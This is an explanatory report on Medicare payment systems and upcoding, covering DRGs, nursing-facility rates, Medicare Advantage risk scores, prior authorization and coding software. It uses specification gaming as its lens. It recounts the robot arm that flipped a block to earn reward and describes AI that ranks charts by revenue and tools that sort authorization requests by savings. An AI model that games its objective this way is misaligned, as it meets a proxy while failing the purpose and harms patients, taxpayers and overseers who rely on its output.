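# Specification gaming by AI in medical coding, prior authorization and claims review

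## How medical claims are paid, and what specification gaming means

Medical coding turns a patient's diagnoses and treatments into standard codes, which American hospitals and doctors send to insurers to claim payment. In prior authorization, an insurer decides whether it will pay for care before the patient receives it. In claims review, an insurer checks a bill, usually after the care is over. Software now does part of the work in all three, and auditors, investigators and patients' lawyers have described cases in which it brought a hospital or an insurer more money at the expense of patients or taxpayers. These cases look similar to what artificial intelligence researchers call specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its objective as written but fails to achieve the purpose behind it.

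Many of the cases concern Medicare, the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over. Medicare spent $1.1 trillion in 2024, according to *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on the program. People can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays hospitals and doctors directly, or join Medicare Advantage, where the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per member to provide the same benefits. The private plans have 35.5 million members in 2026, or 55 percent of those eligible, according to MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage* (2026).

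### One broken hip and three payment designs

An 80-year-old woman falls at home and breaks her hip. A surgeon replaces the joint, and after some days in the hospital she moves to a skilled nursing facility to learn to walk again. This example is invented, but the prices below are Medicare's.

If the patient has traditional Medicare, the surgeon receives a fee for the service. MedPAC gives the fee as $1,162 for a hip replacement and the visits that follow, with a separate payment to the hospital for nurses, equipment and supplies. Each additional scan, visit or procedure brings another fee, so providers have an incentive to do more and bill more. Medicare's pricing strengthens this incentive because Medicare generally aims to set a fee at the average cost of a service, including a share of the building and the machines, while doing one more usually costs less. The provider keeps the difference,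 which is largest where the equipment is expensive and each use costs little, as with advanced imaging. Providers can also raise the bill through the codes they choose for the services they delivered. MedPAC acknowledges that paying for each service also gives doctors less reason to turn away very sick patients, who need more services.

Medicare pays the hospital a set price for the whole stay. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025) explains how Medicare calculates it. For fiscal year 2026, Medicare starts with two base rates, $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, and adjusts both for local wages. It then multiplies them by the weight for the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of hospital stay. The DRG depends on the principal diagnosis (the main problem that required hospital care), up to 24 secondary diagnoses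 and the procedures performed. There are 346 basic categories, and most are split into two or three depending on whether the record includes a complication or accompanying illness and whether it counts as a major one, for a total of 772 DRGs.

Suppose, with made-up weights, that the woman's stay has a weight of 2 without a major complication and 3 with one. Before other adjustments, the hospital would receive about $14,550 without the complication and $21,830 with it. The surgery might be the same in both cases, and one diagnosis in the chart could account for the difference. The hospital's own spending on her has little effect on the payment, because the price reflects the average resources that similar patients use nationwide, according to *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. A hospital therefore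 has good reason to avoid waste, which was the purpose of the design, and an equally good reason to record the higher-paying category.

The hospital also has a reason to discharge a patient early and let someone else bear the cost of her recovery. To counter this, Medicare generally pays the hospital a daily rate instead of the full price when a patient in certain categories leaves at least a day earlier than is typical and goes on to a nursing facility.

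The nursing facility is paid under a hybrid of these arrangements, with Medicare paying a daily rate that depends partly on the patient's recorded condition. The components listed in MedPAC's *Skilled Nursing Facility Services Payment System* (2024) add up to a little over $520 a day for an urban facility in fiscal 2026, before adjustments. Depression, difficulty swallowing and other accompanying illnesses can raise the rate. Coverage normally requires a hospital stay of at least three days first and lasts at most 100 days. From day 21 the patient owes a daily copayment, which was $209.50 in 2025, and the rates for physical and occupational therapy also fall then. The facility can earn more by keeping the patient longer or by recording her as sicker. Upcoding is billing with codes for sicker patients or costlier services than the care or the record supports. Health Policy Alternatives' *Medicare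 Program; Prospective Payment System and Consolidated Billing for Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2026) reports that in April 2026 CMS asked for advice on changing the nursing-facility system to address "case-mix upcoding".

Now suppose she belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the plan a monthly amount for her whether or not she breaks a hip. CMS adjusts that amount using a risk score based largely on her recorded diagnoses, as MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) describes. The plan pays the surgeon, the hospital and the nursing facility out of that money and keeps what is left after administrative costs. It can keep more by recording more illness, which raises the monthly payment, or by paying for less care.

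The hospital and the plan can have opposite interests in the same code. If the hospital adds heart failure to the woman's chart, a plan that pays by DRG may owe more for this stay, but the diagnosis may also raise what Medicare later pays the plan. So one department of an insurer may search for diagnoses while another disputes them, both for sound commercial reasons.

A plan's incentives to spend less on care and record more diagnoses don't prove that anyone is worse off. MedPAC estimates that plans spend 15 to 18 percent less on medical services than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people, yet surveys find broadly similar access to care and satisfaction in the two programs. Some of the care that plans didn't provide was presumably unnecessary. Plans also face quality ratings and legal duties, and their members can leave. Coding intensity is the number and severity of the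 codes recorded for patients in a given state of health. It is higher in the private plans for several reasons, which range from more complete records to fraudulent data, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026).

A decision to send the woman home instead of to a skilled nursing facility can save her plan thousands of dollars. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the average costs in traditional Medicare for 2022 as about $1,907 for 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home and about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. Private plans negotiate their own rates, so the exact saving differs.

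Under all of these designs, the payer learns about the patient mainly from her record, and the people who write the record often work for the party being paid. MedPAC uses "gaming" to mean "strategic behavioral responses that can inappropriately increase payments", and finds that all of Medicare's payment approaches are vulnerable to it. Even without a computer, a clinic can game payments by selling services of little value, and a plan can do so by choosing its doctors to raise its quality scores without improving anyone's care.

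### Who may say no, and when

Traditional Medicare mostly pays first and checks afterwards. The original law prohibited prior authorization in Medicare, and Congress has since allowed it only in specified cases. In American insurance generally, prior authorization was rare until the 1980s, when insurers began to review proposed care themselves. By 2023, 99 percent of members in private Medicare Advantage plans needed it for at least some services, according to a figure cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. These plans received more than 46 million requests in 2022 and denied about 7.4 percent of them, fully or in part.

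The important request for the woman with the broken hip comes when the hospital wants to move her to the nursing facility. Her plan must cover what traditional Medicare covers, so in principle the only question is whether she meets Medicare's criteria for such a stay. The federal regulation, in the version FindLaw published in January 2025, requires a physician or another suitably qualified health professional to review the case before the plan refuses care, in whole or in part, as medically unnecessary. This reviewer is usually a medical director, a physician who works for the insurer or its contractor and may issue denials. The regulation doesn't require such a review for an approval, so a computer could grant one. Employees without clinical training may also deny a request on "administrative" grounds, meaning the terms of the member's plan.

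Insurers told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that their automated tools could only approve requests, and that a physician made any final medical denial. Even if that is so, software can still influence decisions by determining which requests are approved at once and which a person examines, and by recommending a decision to that person. The subcommittee warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

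In a review during a stay, a plan can end coverage it has already approved while the woman is still in the nursing facility. The regulation treats ending an authorized course of treatment early as a new coverage decision, so the same rule about a qualified reviewer applies if the decision is based on medical necessity. The woman receives a notice of the date coverage stops, and she can ask for a fast appeal. CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review* explains that this appeal goes to an outside body under contract with Medicare, not to the plan.

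Under the appeal rule, as FindLaw gives it, she must request an appeal by noon on the day after the notice arrives. The plan then has to prove that ending coverage is right, and the reviewer must decide by the close of business on the day after receiving the necessary information. Coverage runs only to the date on the notice unless the reviewer overrules the plan, so if she stays on and loses, she may have to pay for the extra days herself. She is 80 and a few weeks out of surgery, and she or her family has about a day to weigh that risk.

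Claims review after care is mostly a dispute about money between the provider and the payer. The payer may question whether the record supports the codes or whether the patient needed the service. It may then refuse the claim or pay it at a lower level than billed, which is called downcoding. When outside reviewers check a hospital's DRG for Medicare, physicians must decide the questions about diagnoses and procedures, while people trained in coding handle the technical coding questions, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

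For an ordinary denial, such as a refusal to authorize the nursing facility in the first place, the woman has five levels of appeal. She first asks the plan to reconsider, and if it had found the care unnecessary, a physician who took no part in that decision must review it. If the plan upholds its denial or misses its deadline, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer hired by CMS. The remaining levels are a hearing at the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal judge. Patients sought reconsideration of fewer than one in ten denials in 2022, according to figures cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, so the plan's first decision usually stood.

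### What specification gaming is

The standard definition of specification gaming comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their paper, *Specification gaming*, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many actions and comes to favour those that earn reward. They based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face, because that face would be well off the table if the block were stacked. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

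The height of that face was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what is actually wanted. Proxies are unavoidable, because "stacked" has to become a number before a program can learn from it, just as "how ill is this woman" has to become a set of codes before Medicare can base a payment on it. Objective misspecification is the gap between what the researchers told the system to optimise and what they hoped it would achieve. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the flipped block to this gap, not to the learning algorithm, which worked well. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, since it may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a later paper, describes a related danger, that a proxy reward the system has learned from examples may overlook side effects people care about.

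A payment formula that leaves out something important is misspecified, even if every hospital codes honestly. Gaming begins only when someone or something exploits that omission.

The general version of this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The number of secondary diagnoses in a chart may be a fair guide to how sick a patient is when no payment depends on it. Once payment does depend on it, hospitals will look harder for diagnoses, and the number will rise even among patients whose health has not changed. That rise does not by itself prove wrongdoing, because some of the newly recorded illnesses will be real ones that doctors used to leave out.

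The definition also applies to people. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers without learning the material. They also note that the same behaviour can be seen as a success or a failure depending on the goal. The flipped block is a good result for a researcher testing whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward, but a failure for someone who wanted the blocks stacked.

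### Three questions to ask of each case

That last point makes the term hard to apply to insurance, because the parties want different things. We therefore first need to establish what a system was meant to do and who wanted it to do that. Medicare may want a plan to pay for all necessary care and no more, while the plan's managers may want to spend less on nursing facilities. Software that shortens nursing-facility stays could do exactly what the managers want without doing what Medicare wants.

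The next question is what somebody measured or rewarded, which might be a risk score, a denial rate, the savings from a program or the number of days a patient spends in a facility. Company documents and contracts are better evidence of this than marketing, but outsiders have often seen only part of them.

The third question is what did the optimising. In the Lego example, a learning program did it by searching through possible actions and settling on one that its designers had not foreseen. In medical billing and coverage, it may be a trained model, staff who work to a target, or a company that keeps the tools that make money and drops the ones that do not. A forecast of how long the woman will need nursing care does not optimise anything by itself. But if managers judge employees by how closely actual stays match the forecast, the forecast becomes their target and the employees do the optimising.

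Many of the systems in the cases that follow are fixed rules or simple statistical forecasts, not learning agents. PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna, flags a claim when the diagnosis is not on an approved list for the procedure. A model that a UnitedHealthcare committee considered in 2021 used several "weights" to sort requests into those it could approve automatically and those it would set aside for staff. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, these included how often the company already denied the service and how much it could save by not having a person review an approval. A list of codes cannot discover a loophole, so if such a system raised revenue in a way its stated purpose did not call for, the search for what made money must have happened among the people who wrote the rules, set the targets and decided what to keep. The evidence about those people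 differs in kind from the evidence about a robot arm.

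## 1983 to 2012: hospital billing groups, coding software and electronic records

Hospital billing has a long history of showing how people respond when payment depends on the diagnosis. Until 1984 Medicare reimbursed hospitals for what each stay had cost, so a hospital that spent more received more. In 1983 Congress replaced this with a fixed price for each diagnosis-related group, to give hospitals a reason to control their costs. Hospitals had little experience with the new method. According to *DRG Payment and the Use of Medical Technology*, a chapter from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, 26 hospitals in New Jersey had worked under such prices for two years, and even fewer had done so in Maryland.

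### From diagnosis to price

After a patient goes home, a hospital coder reads her chart and selects the diagnoses that determine her payment group. An illness she had on arrival can count as a complication. Medicare multiplies the hospital's base rate by the group's weight, which is the ratio of the average cost of the group's patients to the average cost of all stays.

The weights in the earlier example of the woman with the broken hip were invented. The payments below use Medicare's real weights for fiscal year 2026, as reproduced in Kentucky Medicaid's price list, *Inpatient Hospital*. They also use that year's combined base rate of $7,277, before any adjustment for local wages or hospital type. IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* gives a slightly higher rate for fiscal 2027, about $7,389.

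| Hospital stay | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hip replaced after a fracture, no major complication | 2.1177 | $15,411 |
| Hip replaced after a fracture, major complication | 2.8702 | $20,886 |
| Hip repaired without a new joint, no complication | 1.6310 | $11,869 |
| Hip repaired without a new joint, ordinary complication | 2.0945 | $15,242 |
| Hip repaired without a new joint, major complication | 2.9123 | $21,193 |

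If the surgeon replaces her hip, one major complication in the record adds about $5,480 to the payment. An ordinary complication adds nothing, because this category has only two levels. If the surgeon repairs the bone instead, an ordinary complication adds about $3,370.

The higher price has a rationale, because patients in the hip-replacement group who have a major complication probably cost more to treat. They stay seven days on average, compared with four and a half for the others. But the recorded complication is only a proxy for cost, and the hospital receives the higher price even when the complication needed hardly any extra care.

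### "DRG creep" and the first chart audits

In 1981, two years before Congress acted, the physician Donald Simborg warned of "DRG creep." *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* quotes his definition of it as "a deliberate and systematic shift in a hospital's reported case mix" to improve reimbursement.

Later writers have used "upcoding" and "DRG creep" loosely. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, a 2026 review, reserves "upcoding" for intentional shifts and uses "DRG creep" for a wider drift that may be accidental or reflect better documentation. Some economists use "upcoding" more broadly. In *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, Dafny and Dranove (2006) apply it to everything from careful documentation of real illnesses to falsified records, so their dollar figures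 may include money that hospitals were entitled to.

Chart audits come closer to separating the two. Hsia, Krushat and Fagan checked hospitals' codes against medical records and found that 61.7 percent of the errors favoured the hospital. Careless mistakes ought to favour the hospital only about half the time. The errors raised the average hospital's case-mix index, the average payment weight of its patients, by 1.9 percent, which is small on one bill but applies across the hospital's Medicare stays.

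The case mix index also rose from year to year, and Medicare needed to know why. For *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index*, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) had a nationally representative sample of 7,887 Medicare charts recoded. They concluded that about two-thirds of the rise between 1986 and 1987 reflected a real increase in patients' complexity. Most of the remaining third came from more complete coding in general. Hospitals received an additional $1 billion because of the rise, most of which appeared justified.

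The case-mix index rose by about 3.3 percent between 1987 and 1988, which cost Medicare $1.5 billion. In *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?*, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991) attributed only half of the rise to patients' greater needs and the rest to changes in coding and administrative practice. Over the same period, Medicare had made recording a complication much more lucrative for hospitals.

### How hospitals responded to a change in prices

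In 1987, 190 of the 473 groups came in pairs for the same diagnosis. The higher-paying group covered everyone aged 70 or over, as well as younger patients with a complication, and the lower-paying group covered the rest. Medicare then found that complications made patients much more expensive to treat but age alone did not. In 1988 it dropped the age rule and recalculated the weights. A hospital that had automatically received the higher price for a 75-year-old now had to record a complication to get it.

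The price gap also widened. Dafny and Dranove calculate that the higher weights rose by 11.3 percent on average and the lower ones fell by 6.2 percent. For nutritional and metabolic disorders, one of the most common pairs, the gap in weights grew from 0.13 to 0.35. At a typical 1988 base payment of $3,165, the gap increased from about $410 to about $1,100 per patient.

This gave researchers something close to an experiment, because prices had changed for a reason unrelated to changes in the cost of care. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, examined the effect on groups that covered 43 percent of Medicare admissions. Her data were a 20 percent sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011). She compared pairs of groups whose price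 gap had grown a lot with pairs whose gap had grown less. Hospitals moved more patients into the higher-paying group where the gap had grown more, and gained an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly.

Dafny also found that treatment changed much less than coding. Except in elective diagnoses, she found little evidence that hospitals spent more on patients in the groups whose prices had risen, kept them longer, operated more often or used more intensive care. Nor did hospitals admit more of these patients. NBER reports that hospitals spent the extra money on patients across all diagnoses. Some patients may therefore have benefited from payments that the coding had raised.

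These results show that price influenced what hospitals recorded, but not how many of the new codes were false. Some of the new codes must have been for real complications that had gone unrecorded, because before 1988 a hospital gained nothing within these pairs by recording a complication for a patient over 69.

Pneumonia is harder to explain in this way. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, a 2001 working paper published in revised form in 2004, Silverman and Skinner studied pneumonia and respiratory infections, two categories of lung disease that doctors often struggle to tell apart. Respiratory infections paid about $2,000 more. They measured the share of patients in the two categories whom hospitals assigned to the most expensive group. Between 1989 and 1996 this share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained nonprofit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit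 and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

Nonprofit hospitals in markets with many for-profit competitors behaved almost like those competitors, and after 1996 the measure fell significantly. Silverman and Skinner attribute the fall to bad publicity and lawsuits. Neither would change which infections patients had, so either the earlier codes had been too high or frightened hospitals began to code too low. With 2026 weights, the top group for respiratory infections still pays about $1,800 more than the top group for simple pneumonia.

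The 1988 change also affected who ran hospitals. Dafny and Dranove estimated each hospital's "room to upcode", the extra Medicare revenue it could get by recording a complication for every patient in a paired group. For the median hospital, this rose from about 1.3 percent of Medicare revenue in 1987 to 6.3 percent in 1988, when typical operating margins were below 2 percent. No hospital could honestly have collected all of it, because some patients had no complications.

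They then followed 2,320 independent hospitals from 1989 to 1992, of which 76 joined for-profit systems, mostly by hiring an outside company to manage them. Hospitals in the top fifth for unused room were 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points more likely to join than those in the bottom fifth, compared with an overall rate of 3.3 percent. The pattern did not appear before 1988 or after 1992, or among hospitals that joined nonprofit systems. Once under for-profit management, hospitals used up their room faster than similar hospitals that stayed independent, gaining about $67,000 a year each. The estimate is imprecise because only 76 hospitals joined, but it suggests that hospitals optimised partly by replacing managers who had left the money uncollected. One for-profit chain also tied managers' bonuses to how often its hospitals coded complications.

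Medicare's general remedy was to reduce the yearly increase in payments to all hospitals. This recovered money from hospitals that coded cautiously as well as from those that coded aggressively, which gave the cautious ones a reason to code more aggressively.

### What the coding software did

To raise their codes, hospitals needed resources as well as willing managers. Dafny and Dranove mention trained coders, sophisticated software and consultants whose annual fees could run into the millions. The software included several kinds of program, which affected the bill at different points.

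A grouper is a program that calculates the payment group by applying Medicare's rules to a patient's diagnosis and procedure codes, age, sex and discharge destination. The same inputs always produce the same group, so the calculation cannot favour anyone. However, Carter and colleagues traced part of the 1986–87 rise in the case-mix index to changes in the grouper program.

An encoder helps the coder choose the grouper's inputs. The coder types a term such as "pneumonia", and the program prompts for the cause, site and related conditions until it reaches a specific code. It can then run the grouper on the draft bill and display the resulting group and payment. This helps prevent errors and omissions. It also means that when a chart could support either of two principal diagnoses, the coder can try both and see which pays more before choosing one. The coder, or the manager who sets the coder's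 targets, decides how to use that information.

Prompts to doctors affect the record itself. A coder may bill only for what the doctor has documented, so hospitals set up documentation programs in which staff, and later software, look for gaps in the chart and ask the doctor about them. Suppose the hip patient's chart lists only "heart failure", which adds nothing to the payment, while acute heart failure would count as a major complication. A documentation specialist sees that she received intravenous drugs for fluid in her lungs and asks the doctor to specify the type of heart failure. If the doctor truthfully answers that it was acute, the hospital receives the extra $5,480 for an illness it did treat.

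Training for documentation staff openly covers payment. Open Exam Prep's *5.2 Prospective Payment Systems*, a study guide, teaches that two patients with identical care can bring very different payments because of the record alone, and says this drives the whole documentation field. If staff question doctors only when the answer could raise the payment, the records will become more complete only in ways that could raise payment, even if every answer is true. Asking a busy doctor a leading question also risks a false answer.

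Computer-assisted coding programs analyzed the text of clinical notes. Before language models, they relied on medical dictionaries, hand-written rules and statistical methods. They searched a note for phrases that matched a diagnosis, proposed a code and highlighted the passage so that a coder could accept or reject it. They had to distinguish "pneumonia" from "no sign of pneumonia" and a patient's own illness from her mother's. They could find a real diagnosis that a coder had missed, but they could also propose one from a phrase that someone had pasted from an old note, and the reviewing coder might not notice. Some of the AI scribes and language-model coders of the 2020s also write the note itself.

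### Electronic records and the 2012 letter

Computer-assisted coding needs notes in electronic form. *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology* describes how the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 combined federal payments for adopting electronic records with penalties for failing to adopt them. The government hoped the records would improve care coordination and reduce medical errors, but they also made long notes very easy to produce.

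The length of the note mattered most for doctors' visits. Medicare's rules at the time based the payment level partly on how much of the patient's history and examination the doctor had documented, as a proxy for the work involved. A template could fill in a normal result for every organ system with a few clicks, and a copying function could add the previous day's findings to the new note.

Hoffer (2023), in *The Electronic Medical Record and Fraudulent Billing*, describes a case from his own medical practice. He referred a man with sciatic pain to a neurosurgeon and received a note describing a full history and physical examination, including normal findings from the eyes and rectum. The patient recalled only that the surgeon had lifted his legs, tapped his knees and looked at his scan. Hoffer considers such notes fraudulent and writes that he received others, but one doctor's experience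 cannot show how common they were.

In September 2012 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, and the attorney general, Eric Holder, wrote to five hospital associations. They said there were indications that some providers were using electronic records to "game the system", including by copying notes from one patient or visit to another. They warned of prosecutions and closer review of bills. The letter did not establish how much of the growth in billing came from false records.

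Researchers who tried to measure this got mixed results. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014) compared hospitals that had newly adopted electronic records with hospitals that had not, and found no meaningful difference in the growth of coded severity or of Medicare payments per stay. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, in *Does Health IT Adoption Lead to Better Information or Worse Incentives?* (2016), used another change in Medicare's prices. *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?* explains that in 2007 Medicare moved to as many as three severity levels per diagnosis, with a higher weight for each step up. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no sign that hospitals with electronic records raised their codes most where the financial gain was largest. Recorded severity did rise for medical patients relative to surgical ones, which they attributed to software that made complete coding easier.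 Medicare paid more as a result, but the pattern did not look like deliberate inflation.

These null results concern hospital stays, while the neurosurgeon's note was for an office visit, where the payment rules gave templates more opportunity to affect payment. An average across hospitals can also hide a few serious offenders. Hospitals without full electronic records already had encoders and documentation staff, so both groups in the comparison had coding software.

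### Separating better records from inflated ones

Medicare had expected recorded severity to rise when it introduced the new prices, because hospitals had kept poor records of diagnoses, according to The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012). This earlier under-recording is the hospitals' best defence, and the chart review by Carter and colleagues supports it for 1986–87. The defence weakens over time, since a hospital can correct its old omissions only once.

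Researchers can test the defence by comparing billing codes with another measure of illness. Bradley, Wasfy and colleagues designed such a study for stays from 2012 onwards, comparing the trend in major complications with two alternative measures of severity. If major complications rise faster than the alternatives, coding is the likelier cause. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior* summarises work by Crespin and colleagues, who analysed about 37.9 million stays in five states. They attributed up to two-thirds of the growth in the highest-paying category to changes in coding, at an estimated cost of $14.6 billion in 2019. This figure, too, covers any change in coding, whether or not the new codes were accurate.

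Another test compares the average severity of patients with and without a recorded complication. Suppose three patients without one have severity scores of 1, 2 and 6, and two patients with one have scores of 8 and 10. The group averages are 3 and 9. If the hospital moves the patient who scores 6 into the group with complications, the averages fall to 1.5 and 8, although nobody's health has changed. A fall in both averages therefore suggests that patients have moved between the groups.

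*Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals*, a study of Norwegian hospitals, found this pattern in patients' age, readmissions and deaths. After adjustment for other characteristics, however, length of stay and accompanying illnesses showed the opposite pattern, and the direct effect of price on coding was very small. The test is also limited because both averages would fall in the same way if the patient who scored 6 had a real but mild complication that the hospital used to overlook.

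Someone has to read the chart to find out which it was, as Carter and colleagues did for the 1980s. This method works only if the chart describes what happened. An auditor who checked the neurosurgeon's bill against his note would have found a complete examination recorded there.

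## 2004 to 2026: the search for extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

A diagnosis in Medicare Advantage can raise the payment for a member's whole year, whereas a hospital's codes raise the price of one stay. CMS began paying plans under the current type of model in 2004. MedPAC quotes the model's designers as wanting categories specific enough to "minimize opportunities for gaming or discretionary coding". MedPAC estimates that the extra diagnoses recorded in private plans will nonetheless have cost Medicare $233 billion from 2007 through 2026.

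### How a diagnosis becomes a year's payment

Medicare pays a plan a base rate multiplied by the member's risk score. The base rate depends on the plan's bid, which is its estimate of what an average member will cost, and on the benchmark, the most Medicare will pay in a given county. Nearly all plans bid below the benchmark and receive part of the difference as a rebate. They must use the rebate for extra benefits or lower charges to members, though some of it covers administration and profit.

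CMS calculates a member's raw risk score by starting with a number for the member's age, sex and circumstances, then adding a number for each recorded condition category, a group of illnesses with similar treatment costs. If a member has several diagnoses from one family, such as different stages of kidney disease, only the most severe counts. Diagnoses from one year determine the next year's payment, so a plan has to report a lifelong illness again every year. Each diagnosis must come from a hospital or a face-to-face visit, which can be by video, and the medical record must support it.

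CMS then makes two corrections. It divides the score by a normalization factor, which keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1.0 as coding habits and the population change. It also takes off a percentage because plans record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) sets the factor at 1.079 and the reduction at 5.9 percent, the smallest the law allows. For 2027, then:

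payment = base rate × (raw score ÷ 1.079) × 0.941

Suppose the plan covering the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip has a base rate of $1,000 a month, and everything already on her record gives a raw score of 1.000. The plan receives about $10,465 for the year. A coder then finds heart failure in her chart. For someone her age who lives at home and is not on Medicaid, the current model adds 0.360 for ordinary heart failure. Her raw score rises to 1.360 and the payment to about $14,233, an increase of almost $3,770. The base rate is invented, but the increase is realistic because MedPAC puts the average value of the 20 most common categories at about $3,400 a year.

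### Where the extra diagnoses come from

Plans begin with data they already hold. A prescription for insulin probably means diabetes, and a heart-failure code that appeared last year but not this year may mean a doctor forgot to report it. The plan can send the doctor a form that lists the suspected conditions and pay for each completed form or each code. Some insurers own the doctors' practices, which makes this easier. MedPAC cites a working paper by Meyers and colleagues that followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary-care practices. The patients' risk scores were 25 percent higher after two years and 35 percent higher after five. They did not use correspondingly more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions did not rise.

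A health risk assessment is a structured interview and check-up, done at a yearly wellness visit or in the member's home, where the plan often sends its own clinician. It can reveal a fall hazard or an untreated illness, and it can also produce a diagnosis from what the patient remembers being told years ago. In 2022 these assessments identified 17.1 million condition categories among 7.7 million members. For 5.7 million of them, MedPAC found no hospital or doctor's service for the condition in the same year.

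Chart review is the search of existing records for diagnoses that nobody reported at the time. In 2022 it identified 33.2 million diagnosis categories, of which only 9 million appeared in no other record of a visit that year. MedPAC estimates that the diagnoses found only through chart review brought plans $24 billion in 2023.

MedPAC notes, citing vendors' own material from 2020, that some plans and vendors appear to use artificial intelligence to select the charts most likely to raise revenue. A simple version would multiply the chance of a missing code by its value. Suppose one chart has a 10 percent chance of containing a missed diagnosis worth $5,000, and another has a 40 percent chance of containing one worth $1,000. The first has an expected value of $500 and the second $400, so the reviewer opens the first, although the second is four times as likely to need correcting. A chart with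 a code that should be removed has a negative value and ranks last. The calculation is correct and the model may predict very well, but the plan is using it to find revenue instead of errors.

### Why a review that only adds codes overpays

Suppose 20 of a plan's members have heart failure. Doctors reported it for 14 of them, missed the other six, and mistakenly reported it for four members who don't have it. At $3,400 a code, the correct payment is $68,000.

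| | Codes on file | Payment | Compared with the correct amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 18 | $61,200 | $6,800 too little |
| Review adds the 6 missed codes | 24 | $81,600 | $13,600 too much |
| Review also deletes the 4 wrong codes | 20 | $68,000 | Correct |

Every code that the one-sided review added was correct. The plan had been underpaid, and its complaint about missing codes was fair. It is now overpaid by twice the amount it was underpaid before, because unsupported codes had partly offset the missing ones and the plan corrected only the mistakes that cost it money.

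Even the honest review in the last row can lead Medicare to pay more than it intended. CMS estimates the payment weight of each diagnosis using data from traditional Medicare, where doctors have little financial reason to list every illness. If they record 16 of every 20 cases of heart failure, the cost of treating the other four still appears in Medicare's spending, and the statistical model attributes it to the diagnoses that were recorded, which makes their weights too high. A plan that records all 20 cases is then paid twice for those four, once through the inflated weights and again through the four extra codes. The 5.9 percent reduction exists to offset this, but it takes the same share from a plan that codes cautiously as from one that searches every chart.

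Plans that code cautiously also lose customers, because members choose plans largely for extra benefits and a higher risk score lets a plan offer more of them. MedPAC gives an example of three plans that cover the same people at the same cost. The first has a risk score of 0.97 and can offer each member $15 a month in extra benefits. The second has the same score but a five-star quality rating, and can offer $49. The third has raised its score to 1.03 through coding and can offer $52. Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner, said that the program "creates irresistible incentives to play the game", according to Healthcare Dive.

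### What the extra codes cost

In their 2020 paper, *Upcoding*, the economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton measured coding without seeing any charts. They used the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whether in private plans or traditional Medicare. If people only move from one program to the other, the county's average health stays the same, so its average score should too. But the score rose where private plans grew. Geruso and Layton estimated that private plan members' scores were 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare, with the largest effect where insurer and provider were most closely integrated. The method cannot separate true codes from false ones, since both raise the average.

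The health department's inspector general looked for diagnoses with no matching record of treatment. In 2019 the office estimated that diagnoses found only in chart reviews brought plans $6.7 billion for 2017, and more than 99 percent of the chart reviews it examined had added diagnoses. In 2024 it estimated that diagnoses found only in health risk assessments, or in chart reviews linked to them, brought in $7.5 billion for 2023. Such a diagnosis may be wrong. If it is right, the member apparently went a year without treatment for a serious illness, which is arguably worse.

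MedPAC's figure for assessments alone in 2023 is $15 billion, twice the inspector general's total. The inspector general traced almost two-thirds of that total to home visits and the chart reviews linked to them, while MedPAC attributes about 80 percent of its figure to wellness visits and first check-ups. Differences in what each counted presumably explain much of this, but whether home visits deserve their reputation as the main source depends on which count is used.

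For 2026, MedPAC projects that members' risk scores will be about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. After the 5.9 percent reduction, about 4 percent remains, which is worth $22 billion.

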